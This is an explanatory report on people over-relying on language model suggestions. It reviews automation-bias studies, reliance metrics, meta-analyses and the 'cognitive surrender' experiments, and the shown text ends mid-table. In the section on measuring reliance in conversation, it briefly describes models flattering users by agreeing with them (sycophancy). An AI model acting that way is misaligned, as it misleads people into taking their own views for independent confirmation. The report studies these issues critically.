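# Over-reliance on language model suggestions in human decisions: how shortcuts replace deliberation and what happens to the result

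## What over-reliance means and where the idea comes from

Over-reliance on a language model means adopting a suggestion that is wrong, or handing over a task that a person should have kept. A language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. A suggestion is any output that a person may adopt, whether a final answer or part of the work, such as a summary, list, label or plan. Engineers and psychologists encountered the same error in control rooms and cockpits decades before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from those settings.

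An experiment from spring 2023 shows the error plainly. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 people to imagine running an urban delivery service and to choose the better SUV from each of five pairs. The better car had more cargo space relative to its length. Fifty-one participants used a search tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which replied in prose, and the rest used an ordinary search engine. The first four pairs were easy for the model. For the fifth, the researchers picked a car they knew the model tended to get wrong, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car appear smaller.

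On that last pair, 93% of the people using ordinary search chose correctly, against 47% of those using the model. Of the 30 people who asked the model only one question, 23 got a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong car. Most of the 23 had pasted in the task's wording, while the seven who got a right answer had tended to rephrase it, so the outcome depended a good deal on luck. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked about the same car or measurement again. Afterwards the two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, which suggests that the people using the model had not noticed anything wrong.

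The researchers chose the car because the model failed on it, and models have improved a great deal since, so the 47% doesn't predict how often people go wrong with a model. On the four easy pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate (95% with the model, 92% without). Over the whole experiment, people with the model took roughly half as long per choice (1.6 minutes, against 3.4). Accepting the model's suggestion was therefore sensible for four of the five choices, though the same habit produced the mistake on the fifth.

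### Reliance, trust and deliberation

Reliance on a model is the act of adopting what it suggests. It differs from trust, which *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a tired employee may adopt a suggestion they half doubt because it saves an hour. Anyone who audits decisions should distinguish the two, because a survey of how much staff trust a tool does not measure what they do with its output.

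*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance as accepting a wrong output or delegating when delegation is undesirable, and this report uses both parts of that definition. A wrong output is easy to recognise where a right answer exists, as with cargo space. Recognising undesirable delegation requires a judgement about which tasks a person ought to keep, and reasonable people will disagree about that. Under-reliance means rejecting, or never seeking, a suggestion that would have improved the decision.

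The term "over-reliance" describes people's behavior without explaining its cause. The 23 people who chose the wrong car may have trusted the model too much, or they may not have cared enough about an imaginary delivery business to check.

Deliberation is effortful thinking in which a person weighs evidence and alternatives before deciding. Someone can use a tool heavily and still deliberate. Cognitive offloading means handing a bounded piece of mental work to a tool while keeping control of the reasoning. For example, a car buyer might look up four measurements and use a calculator for the division. A buyer who instead pastes the whole question into a language model and accepts whichever car it suggests keeps little control of the reasoning. Researchers now use a separate term, cognitive surrender, for adopting a model's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny.

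### Control rooms and cockpits

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the underlying difficulty in process plants, with examples from flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over needs skill, and skill fades without practice, so even an experienced operator may have lost it after years of monitoring. Bainbridge also cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

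Bainbridge's deeper point is that if a plant brings in a computer because human judgement is not good enough for a task, the operator has no better judgement with which to overrule it. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge writes. The same problem arises when an employee must review a model's output on a subject the employee could not have handled alone.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided the ways people deal with automation into four categories. Use is voluntarily switching an automatic system on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor the system poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting a system that would have helped. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without regard for the people who will work with it, which Parasuraman and Riley argue encourages both misuse and disuse. An investigation that looks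 only at the employee who accepted a suggestion can easily overlook abuse.

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to favour an automated aid over other evidence. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid failed to flag it.

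Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both in a simulated flight task. Each of the 80 student participants flew eight short flights, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while also watching a set of gauges and a map. Across the eight flights, 100 events required a button press, either because a gauge ran into the red or because the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of the students worked with a computer aid that signaled these events and indicated which action to take. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments never were. The aid gave no prompt for six events, gave a directive that the instruments contradicted for six others, and was right for the remaining 88.

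*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, gives the detailed counts. On average, students without the aid missed 0.18 of the six unprompted events (3%), while students with the aid missed 2.44 (41%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and one followed none.

The omission figure is the stronger evidence, because both groups faced identical events and differed only in having the aid. The commission figure has no comparison group, since people without the aid had no wrong directives to follow. It is still striking, because the students followed wrong directives over gauges they knew to be perfect, even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. They guessed that its directives were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

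In the study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, and students without it to 83.68. Students with the aid got about eleven more right on the 88 ordinary events but about six fewer on the twelve where the aid failed. The researchers say in their abstract that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true only of those twelve events. A manager who looked only at the total would see the net benefit and miss the serious new kind of error that the aid introduced.

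Pilots did no better in a related test than the students who took part for course credit. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes how the researchers had pilots fly a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, during which the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

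Asking people how they decided is not enough to establish whether they over-relied on a suggestion. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots describing their decisions after simulated flights were likely to "remember" cues that they had expected to see but that had not been there. An auditor who relies on interviews may therefore collect sincere accounts of checks that never happened.

### The opposite failure

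People also reject good automation. Lee and See describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the potential benefits. They contrast this with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground.

Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Even an accurate alarm can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. If an alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds wrongly in only 1% of normal checks, but only one check in 10,000 involves a real fault, it will give about a hundred false alarms for every correct one. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding reasonably to experience, but will also ignore it when there is a real fault.

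Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that people would have accepted from a human being. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the term to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, and list an inflated view of one's own ability and distrust after past errors among the possible causes of under-reliance. The findings on aversion are mixed, though, and in some experiments people prefer the algorithm's advice to a person's. A blanket warning against the tool may lead people to adopt fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer right ones.

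### What a language model changes

Nobody has a good figure for how common over-reliance on language models is outside the laboratory. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label which of 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database involved people relying on any kind of AI system without adequate checks. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025, as did the use of AI generally. These reports reflect press attention and the spread of the technology as much as behaviour, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence of harm consists largely of isolated cases. They attribute this partly to unsuitable measures. Unlike the students' flight aid, a language model does not have one narrow job, a known error rate or a row of perfect gauges beside it.

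An alarm covers one condition, and a classifier, a program that sorts cases into fixed categories such as "benign" and "malignant", covers one question, so its owner can work out how often it errs. A language model answers questions about cargo space, a contract clause or a quarrel with a colleague, all in the same assured prose. No single error rate applies, so people have to guess how good the next answer will be from the ones they have seen. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people struggle to apply what they learned about a model in one field to another. Lee and See would call this a lack of specificity, meaning that people trust the machine as a whole instead of adjusting their trust to how well it does each task. The range of questions also makes the auditor's totals hard to interpret. Adopting 90% of suggestions may be sensible for one kind of question and reckless for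 the next, and many questions, such as those about careers, have no agreed right answer to count against.

Better models may not cure over-reliance. They make fewer mistakes, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the remaining ones are harder to spot. Those mistakes are also rare, and the operators Bainbridge described were worst at catching rare faults in a display that was nearly always right.

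A language model can give reasons for its suggestions, which a warning light cannot. A pilot who doubts a warning light has to look at another instrument, but a language model's supporting evidence often comes from the same source as its claim. Spatharioti and colleagues instructed their model to show its work, yet a participant who checked the division would have learned nothing about whether the cargo figure was right. Reading the reasons feels like checking, and looks like it on a screen recording, even when it brings in no independent evidence. Reasons do sometimes expose a gap in logic that a bare label would have hidden. But they also make reliance harder to identify, because a person may accept the model's argument and reject its recommendation, or do the reverse, and it is unclear whether either counts as reliance.

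Reliance is also hard to measure in conversation. Many experiments use a design borrowed from research on human advice, in which a person gives an answer, sees the advice and answers again, and the shift between the two answers measures reliance. A long conversation may have no such first answer, because by the time the person states a view, the model may have already supplied the framing, the options and much of the wording. Models also tend to agree with their users (sycophancy), so people can get their own opinion back and take it for confirmation. The transcript then shows no change of mind, which would count as no reliance under the older measure.

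Over-reliance can also occur when the model only prepares information for a decision. Suppose a manager has it summarise forty job applications, reads the summaries and chooses carefully. If one summary leaves out that the candidate holds a licence the job requires, and the manager passes that candidate over, the manager has made an error of omission much like the students' when the aid gave no prompt. The students had a gauge in front of them that showed the missed event, but the manager would have to open the original application, which is the work the summary was meant to save. An auditor who examines the final choice will find that a human made it for sound reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers often describe over-reliance as errors of commission. Counting the wrong suggestions that people adopted will not detect a fact that nobody saw.

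## How to judge whether reliance made a decision worse

To judge whether a suggestion made a decision worse, an auditor has to know whether the suggestion was right and what the person would have decided without it, and a log of adopted suggestions contains neither.

A person can follow a suggestion or reject it, and the suggestion can be right or wrong, which makes four outcomes. Following a right suggestion and rejecting a wrong one are both good. Following a wrong suggestion is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. On a yes-or-no question, these outcomes determine whether the final decision is right. With more than two possible answers, a person can reject a wrong suggestion and still pick another wrong answer.

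The agreement rate, the share of suggestions that people follow, counts following a right suggestion the same as following a wrong one. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them right, to a person who follows seven of the ten. The agreement rate is 70% whichever seven the person follows, but the number of right decisions varies. If the person follows the seven right recommendations, all ten final decisions are right. If the person follows all three wrong recommendations and only four of the right ones, just four final decisions are right. Someone who could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones would get 58% of the decisions right on average.

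Agreement with the model includes cases in which the person would have chosen the same answer anyway. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the model's answer. This measure excludes those cases, but it counts a switch from wrong to right the same as a switch from right to wrong.

Asking people how much they rely on the model doesn't reliably show how much they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' self-reported reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

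A person can follow a wrong suggestion without having used bad judgement. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn to spot, from random ones, which don't. If a model is more accurate than the person and all its errors are random, the person does best by always following it, even though some of its suggestions will be wrong. An auditor who looks only at those failures will see over-reliance in each one, although no available policy would have done better.

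### Answering before and after the advice

Schemmer and colleagues use the two-answer design from research on human advice. The first answer, which the person gives before seeing the suggestion, stands in for what they would have decided alone. They set aside the cases where the first answer already matches the suggestion, since nobody can tell there whether the person relied on the model or on themselves. Two measures cover the rest:

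- **Relative AI reliance** takes the cases where the person began wrong and the suggestion was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** takes the cases where the person began right and the suggestion was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept the right answer.

A perfect score is 1 on both measures. Someone who adopts every suggestion scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who ignores the model scores the reverse.

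Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the model's verdict, and half also saw which words had influenced it. When participants were initially wrong and the model was right, those who saw only the verdict switched to the model's answer in 30% of cases, compared with 39% for those who also saw the words, a borderline significant difference. When participants were initially right and the model was wrong, the two groups kept their answer in 72% and 69% of cases, which was not a significant difference. The participants' main problem was relying on the model too little, and the explanations reduced this slightly without helping them catch the model's errors.

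An overall score for appropriate reliance can suggest that explanations help people catch mistakes even when the data don't show that they do. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised this score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

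Researchers also disagree about what to count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and ten used an older one that counts every wrong final answer matching a wrong suggestion as over-reliance, even if the person had given that answer beforehand. Suppose a model makes 20 wrong suggestions on yes-or-no questions. In eight cases the person had already chosen the same wrong answer, and in three of the other twelve the person switched from the right answer to the wrong one. The older method gives an over-reliance rate of 55% (11 of 20), and the newer one gives 25% (3 of 12). The newer figure is a better estimate of the damage the suggestions did, because the older one also includes errors the person had made before seeing them.

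Asking people to answer before they see the suggestion changes the task, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge. People who have already worked on a question may be less inclined to accept a wrong suggestion, but they may also cling to their first answer when the suggestion is right. In much ordinary work, the suggestion is there from the start. The alternative is to have a separate group do the same cases without the model, as in the SUV and flight experiments. This doesn't change the task, but it shows only the model's average effect, not which individual decisions it changed.

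### When the pair beats the person, and when it beats the model

Whether reliance pays off overall depends on four numbers:

- p is the model's accuracy.
- a is the person's final accuracy when the model is right.
- b is the person's final accuracy when the model is wrong.
- h is the person's accuracy without the model.

The model is right in a share p of cases and wrong in the remaining 1 − p, so the accuracy of the pair, A, is a weighted average:

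A = p·a + (1 − p)·b

The pair beats the unaided person when A is greater than h. Subtracting b from both sides gives p·(a − b) > h − b, so, as long as a is larger than b, the condition is

p > (h − b)/(a − b)

The pair beats the model when A is greater than p, which rearranges to

(1 − p)·b > p·(1 − a)

The left side is the share of cases in which the person ends up right despite a wrong suggestion. The right side is the share in which the person ends up wrong despite a right one. So the person has to correct more errors than they introduce, which is the same condition that Schoeffer and colleagues derive for yes-or-no decisions. Solving for p gives p < b/(1 − a + b), so a model can be too accurate for a given person to improve on.

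In an invented example, a person making yes-or-no decisions is right 70% of the time alone (h = 0.70), and a model is right 80% of the time (p = 0.80). With the model's help, the person is right in 95% of the cases where the model is right (a = 0.95) and in 45% of those where it is wrong (b = 0.45). The person is then right 85% of the time overall (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.85), more often than either does alone. If the person stops checking the model's answers and b falls to 0.15, overall accuracy drops to 79%.

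| Outcome | Person checks (b = 0.45) | Person stops checking (b = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a right suggestion | 76 | 76 |
| Rejects a right suggestion | 4 | 4 |
| Rejects a wrong suggestion | 9 | 3 |
| Follows a wrong suggestion | 11 | 17 |
| Right decisions in total | 85 | 79 |
| Agreement with the model | 87 | 93 |

In the right-hand column, the person agrees with the model more often, but the pair is less accurate. The pair still beats the unaided person by nine points, so a company that compares only decisions made with and without the model would report a success. But the person now corrects three of the model's wrong answers and changes four of its right answers to wrong ones, so the company would do slightly better by using the model's answers unedited. When the person checks the model's answers, the pair beats both the model alone and the unaided person for any p between 0.50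 and 0.90. When the person has stopped checking, that range shrinks to between about 0.69 and 0.75.

The right-hand column also shows why people disagree about whether a case is over- or under-reliance. Of the 21 wrong decisions, 17 come from following wrong suggestions, which looks like over-reliance. Yet the person would score a point higher by following the model every time, which looks like under-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out this contradiction in published experiments.

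One way to judge reliance is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always picks whichever answer, the person's or the model's, is more likely to be right. Some of people's shortfall against this ideal comes from following the model too often or too rarely (reliance loss). The rest comes from following it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). The distinction matters because telling people how accurate the model is may reduce reliance loss, but it won't help them recognise which suggestions are bad.

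The right comparison for b in the formula is unaided accuracy on the same cases, not h, because the cases a model gets wrong may be hard for everyone. If unaided people would get only 15% of them right, a b of 0.15 means the suggestions did no harm there.

The other mistake is to assume that a and b stay the same when the model changes. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people over-relied on highly accurate systems and under-relied on poor ones. Suppose the invented company upgrades to a model that is right 90% of the time, and its staff respond by checking less, so that b falls from 0.45 to 0.15. The pair's accuracy rises from 85% to 87%, but the new model alone would score 90%.

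Small samples can also make a human-model pair look better than it is. In the ten-decision example from Schoeffer and colleagues, a person who follows seven of the ten recommendations at random has about an 18% chance of beating the model.

### What the experiments add up to

In the best-known synthesis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. To combine different kinds of scores, they used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations.

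On average, the pairs did better than the human alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever member was better alone (g = −0.23). The second standard is demanding because researchers know which member was better only after the experiment, while a manager often has to choose beforehand.

The average combines results that differed by type of task. The pairs did worse than the better partner alone on tasks where people chose between set options (g = −0.27), and better on tasks where they created something, such as text or images (g = 0.19). The 34 results from creative tasks were too few to distinguish that gain from zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

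Whether the human or the AI was better alone mattered even more. When the human was better, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which people did different tasks with the same interface and a model that was 73% accurate. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize, plausibly, that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model.

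Most of those experiments predate the wide use of language models, and *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone show no overall loss. So it was reasonable to wonder whether the finding was out of date.

A newer synthesis suggests that it isn't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI and drew on almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, human-AI pairs again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the pairs again did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outliers).

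AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. A model from another developer checked 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes, though the researchers describe their own checks as small. A bigger weakness is that only 171 of the 1,955 cases, less than a tenth, can show whether the model would have done better by itself.

Neither synthesis measures over-reliance. A person working with a model can do worse than the model alone, either by following its mistakes or by overruling it when it is right. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in a psychology magazine, stresses overruling. It says that people responsible for a decision want to contribute something and underestimate the system's accuracy. Where overruling is the cause, urging staff to be more sceptical of the model would make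 their decisions worse.

Despite this shortfall, people can still add something. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which combining doctors' and AI models' answers gave better results than either group alone, because the two made different errors. Such gains come from pooling separate judgements, which is easier than asking one person who has seen the model's answer to decide when to believe it. Vaccaro and colleagues also found in 2026 that pairs tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though they caution that this analysis was exploratory and can't establish cause.

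### Judging text and code

In the formula, a suggestion is either right or wrong, but a report or a program can be right in most places and wrong in one, and some of its qualities are a matter of taste. Schemmer and colleagues designed their measures for tasks with set categories, so the measures need some adaptation for open-ended work.

One approach is to break the output into parts that someone can check. For the summaries of job applications, an auditor could list the facts that the hiring decision depends on, such as licences and years of experience, and look for each one in the original application, the model's summary and the manager's notes. The auditor can then assign one of the four outcomes to each fact. If the summary omits a licence, that counts as a wrong suggestion, and the notes show whether the manager recovered it. The list has to come from the original applications, because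 a list made from the summaries would have the same gaps.

Whether a programmer relied too much on a model depends on the standard used to judge the code. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts suggestions containing security vulnerabilities. If a model writes ten functions that all do their job, but one would let an attacker read the customer database, all ten pass a test of whether the program works and only nine pass a security review. A programmer who accepted all ten has over-relied by the security standard but not by the functional one, so evaluators have to choose the standard before they start measuring.

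When work isn't simply right or wrong, graders can score the finished product without knowing how it was made. The formula still works if p is the share of drafts that meet a set standard, and a and b are the average final scores after acceptable and flawed drafts. But p is no longer the model's own score, so someone has to grade the unedited drafts by the same rules. Few studies of generative AI have done this.

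How much a person edits is a poor substitute for these measures. An editor can rewrite every sentence of a memo and miss its one false figure, when correcting that figure was the only change that mattered. Counting errors has a similar problem, since a wrong dose in a treatment plan matters more than any number of clumsy phrases. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that include how serious different errors are, as well as time and money. A company could then decide, for instance, whether halving the time per choice is worth a few more mistakes.

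Where a question has no agreed answer, graders can still check the facts and look for missing options, but they can't score the decision.

### What planted errors can show

Researchers often plant errors, either by inventing wrong suggestions or by picking cases that a model is known to get wrong, because natural errors are too rare to study efficiently. If a model has a 2% error rate, 1,000 ordinary cases will contain about 20 wrong suggestions. If people catch nine of them, the estimate of b, the share of wrong suggestions that people catch, is 0.45, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.23 to 0.67. Planting errors provides enough wrong suggestions to measure b more precisely and to test whether a warning or a redesign improves it.

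Planted errors cannot show how often people go wrong in everyday use, because the researcher has chosen how often the model is right (p). Working with the model, the invented person who checks (a = 0.95, b = 0.45) scores 85% if the model is right in 80% of cases. If the researcher selects cases so that the model is right in only 40% of them, the same person scores 65%, which is worse than the 70% they would manage alone. Both results would be accurate, but a finding that the model made people worse would mostly reflect how the researcher selected the cases.

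Schemmer and colleagues tested people on hotel reviews with a model that was 86% accurate on reviews in general, but they chose the reviews so that the model would be right on exactly half. In the group that saw only the model's verdicts, people scored about 54% after the advice, which beat the model's 50%. With the usual mix of reviews, the formula gives them an accuracy of roughly 65%, far below the model's 86%. This estimate assumes that their own skill was about equal on the reviews the model got right and wrong, and that they would have behaved the same way with the usual mix.

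Studies that plant errors at a high rate may make people look more vigilant than they would be at work. People have more reason to be suspicious of a model that is wrong half the time than of one that is nearly always right.

Other features of experiments bias the results in the opposite direction. Participants often have little knowledge of the subject and little at stake. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Made-up errors may be easier or harder to notice than those of a real model.

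Experiments rarely give people a chance to learn, either. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 synthesis and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback. Human–AI pairs seemed to do somewhat better in those, but the evidence is tentative, and none of the studies directly compared feedback with no feedback. At work, some people find out quickly that a suggestion was bad, while others, such as a manager who doesn't hear what became of a rejected candidate, never do.

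An organisation can estimate its own p from a random sample of real cases, and its own a and b by mixing a few planted errors into normal work. The planted errors need to be rare enough that staff don't start to expect them, and the organisation has to remove every one before anybody acts on it.

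## What people do when the model offers a final answer

People who ask a language model for a complete answer usually adopt it, even when it is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026) coined the term "cognitive surrender" for this behavior in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments with 1,372 people.

The participants worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each has a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind but can be ruled out with a little arithmetic. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents. Many people first think it costs ten, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

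Participants with access could open a chat with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and ask it anything, or ignore it. Instructions hidden from participants made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation. Participants could have caught the errors with a little arithmetic.

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory, with 121 people who had no assistant and 238 who had one. People with access consulted the assistant on 54.4% of the puzzles where it was right and 52.8% of those where it was wrong. After consulting it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71.0% when the assistant was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

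The last two figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat. Judging from the follow rates, people who left it closed did about as well as people with no assistant (roughly 45% right), so nearly all of the effect came from the puzzles on which they consulted it. When they consulted an assistant that was wrong, they solved at most one puzzle in five.

The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence. The planted errors were mistakes people tend to make on their own, and people without the assistant missed 54% of the puzzles. Some of those who gave the assistant's wrong answer would therefore have given it anyway, but Shaw and Nave did not collect answers before people saw the assistant's, so nobody can tell which ones. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

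People differed a good deal in how likely they were to follow a wrong answer. The odds of doing so were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI, and about three-quarters lower for each additional standard deviation on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence (reasoning with unfamiliar problems). People who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the assistant less often and did better when it was wrong, but once they had consulted it, they were not reliably more likely to reject a wrong answer.

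Shaw and Nave pooled every case from all three experiments in which someone consulted a wrong assistant. They classed 73.2% as surrender, because the person gave the assistant's answer, and 19.7% as cognitive offloading, because the person rejected it and got the puzzle right. In the other 7.1%, the person rejected the assistant's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. This classification uses only the final answer, so someone who worked through the explanation, made the same mistake and agreed counts as having surrendered. The figures also leave out anyone who pasted in a right answer unread. The 73.2% therefore measures how often people adopted errors, and only indirectly how little they thought.

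### Time pressure, pay and feedback

A time limit made people worse at the puzzles but did not clearly change how they used the assistant. In Study 2, 485 people had the assistant for every puzzle except one, and 228 of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the assistant, 46.9% of people without the time limit were right, compared with 32.6% of people with it. Both groups consulted the assistant on about half of the other puzzles, and they followed its wrong answers at similar rates (74.6% without the time limit and 72.3% with it).

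Shaw and Nave looked separately at the 315 people who consulted the assistant at least twice. Under time pressure, these frequent users solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the assistant was right, far more than people with unlimited time solved alone, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. Without the time limit, frequent users solved 80.0% when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. They trusted AI more than the other participants did and enjoyed effortful thinking less, so their results may not apply to everyone. But the same people saw both right and wrong answers, so their personalities cannot explain why they solved fewer puzzles when the assistant was wrong.

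Study 3 tested whether pay and feedback would make people more careful. Of its 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received when they asked the model for help, against 20.0% in the comparison group. They also followed slightly more of the right ones (92.2%, against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Because this group received both pay and feedback, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

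Pay and feedback made people better at the puzzles generally, but there was no sign that they reduced the harm from a wrong assistant. On the one puzzle without the assistant, 64.2% of the group with pay and feedback were right, against 42.4% of the comparison group. When the assistant was wrong, accuracy fell to 45.5% and 30.7%, drops of about 19 and 12 points. The difference between the two drops could easily be chance.

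### How often the model has to be right

Shaw and Nave made their assistant wrong about half the time, so their results are a poor guide to any model that a company would choose to use. The break-even formula from the previous section, p > (h − b)/(a − b), estimates when access helps at other error rates. Here p is the share of the time the assistant is right, h is unaided accuracy, and a and b are accuracy when the assistant is right and when it is wrong. For Study 1, the formula gives (0.458 − 0.315)/(0.710 − 0.315) = 0.36, so access raises average accuracy once the model is right more than about 36% of the time. Even in the experiment, average accuracy was about 51% with access, five points higher than without it.

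| Group | Unaided (h) | Assistant right (a) | Assistant wrong (b) | Break-even (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The threshold is highest for the people with pay and feedback because they did so well alone. An assistant that was right half the time didn't help them. They scored 63.3% on the puzzle with access to it and 64.2% without it. A model may therefore improve a careless team's decisions without helping a careful team.

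With a good model, the main problem becomes under-reliance. If the Study 1 participants had behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would have solved 67% of the puzzles, 23 percentage points fewer than the assistant alone. Most of that gap would come from puzzles on which they never asked the assistant. Some real teams also rely too little on AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that teams answering questions with AI advice missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct suggestion, while wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

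These extrapolations assume that a and b would stay the same with a more accurate assistant, though people would probably ask it more often and check it less. They also assume that a real model's errors would fall evenly across easy and hard puzzles, as Shaw and Nave arranged by randomising them. All the planted errors were tempting, and people would presumably have rejected obvious errors more often, such as a price of four dollars for the ball.

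The formula also counts every wrong answer as equally bad. In many jobs, giving a confident wrong answer is much worse than admitting ignorance, which at least prompts someone to find out. Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people would have admitted that they didn't know.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked each person six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could decline to answer any question. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, because a model trained on online text is likely to invent them. The model they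 used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

In Study 1a, participants could put the questions to the live model, which failed to reply to about 10% of requests. In the later studies, participants saw one of three answers the researchers had recorded from the model for each question. Some participants in Studies 2, 3 and 4 also gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 4, the model's answer appeared beside each question automatically.

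| Study | Declined, no model | Declined, with model | Right, no model | Right, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (unasked), no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
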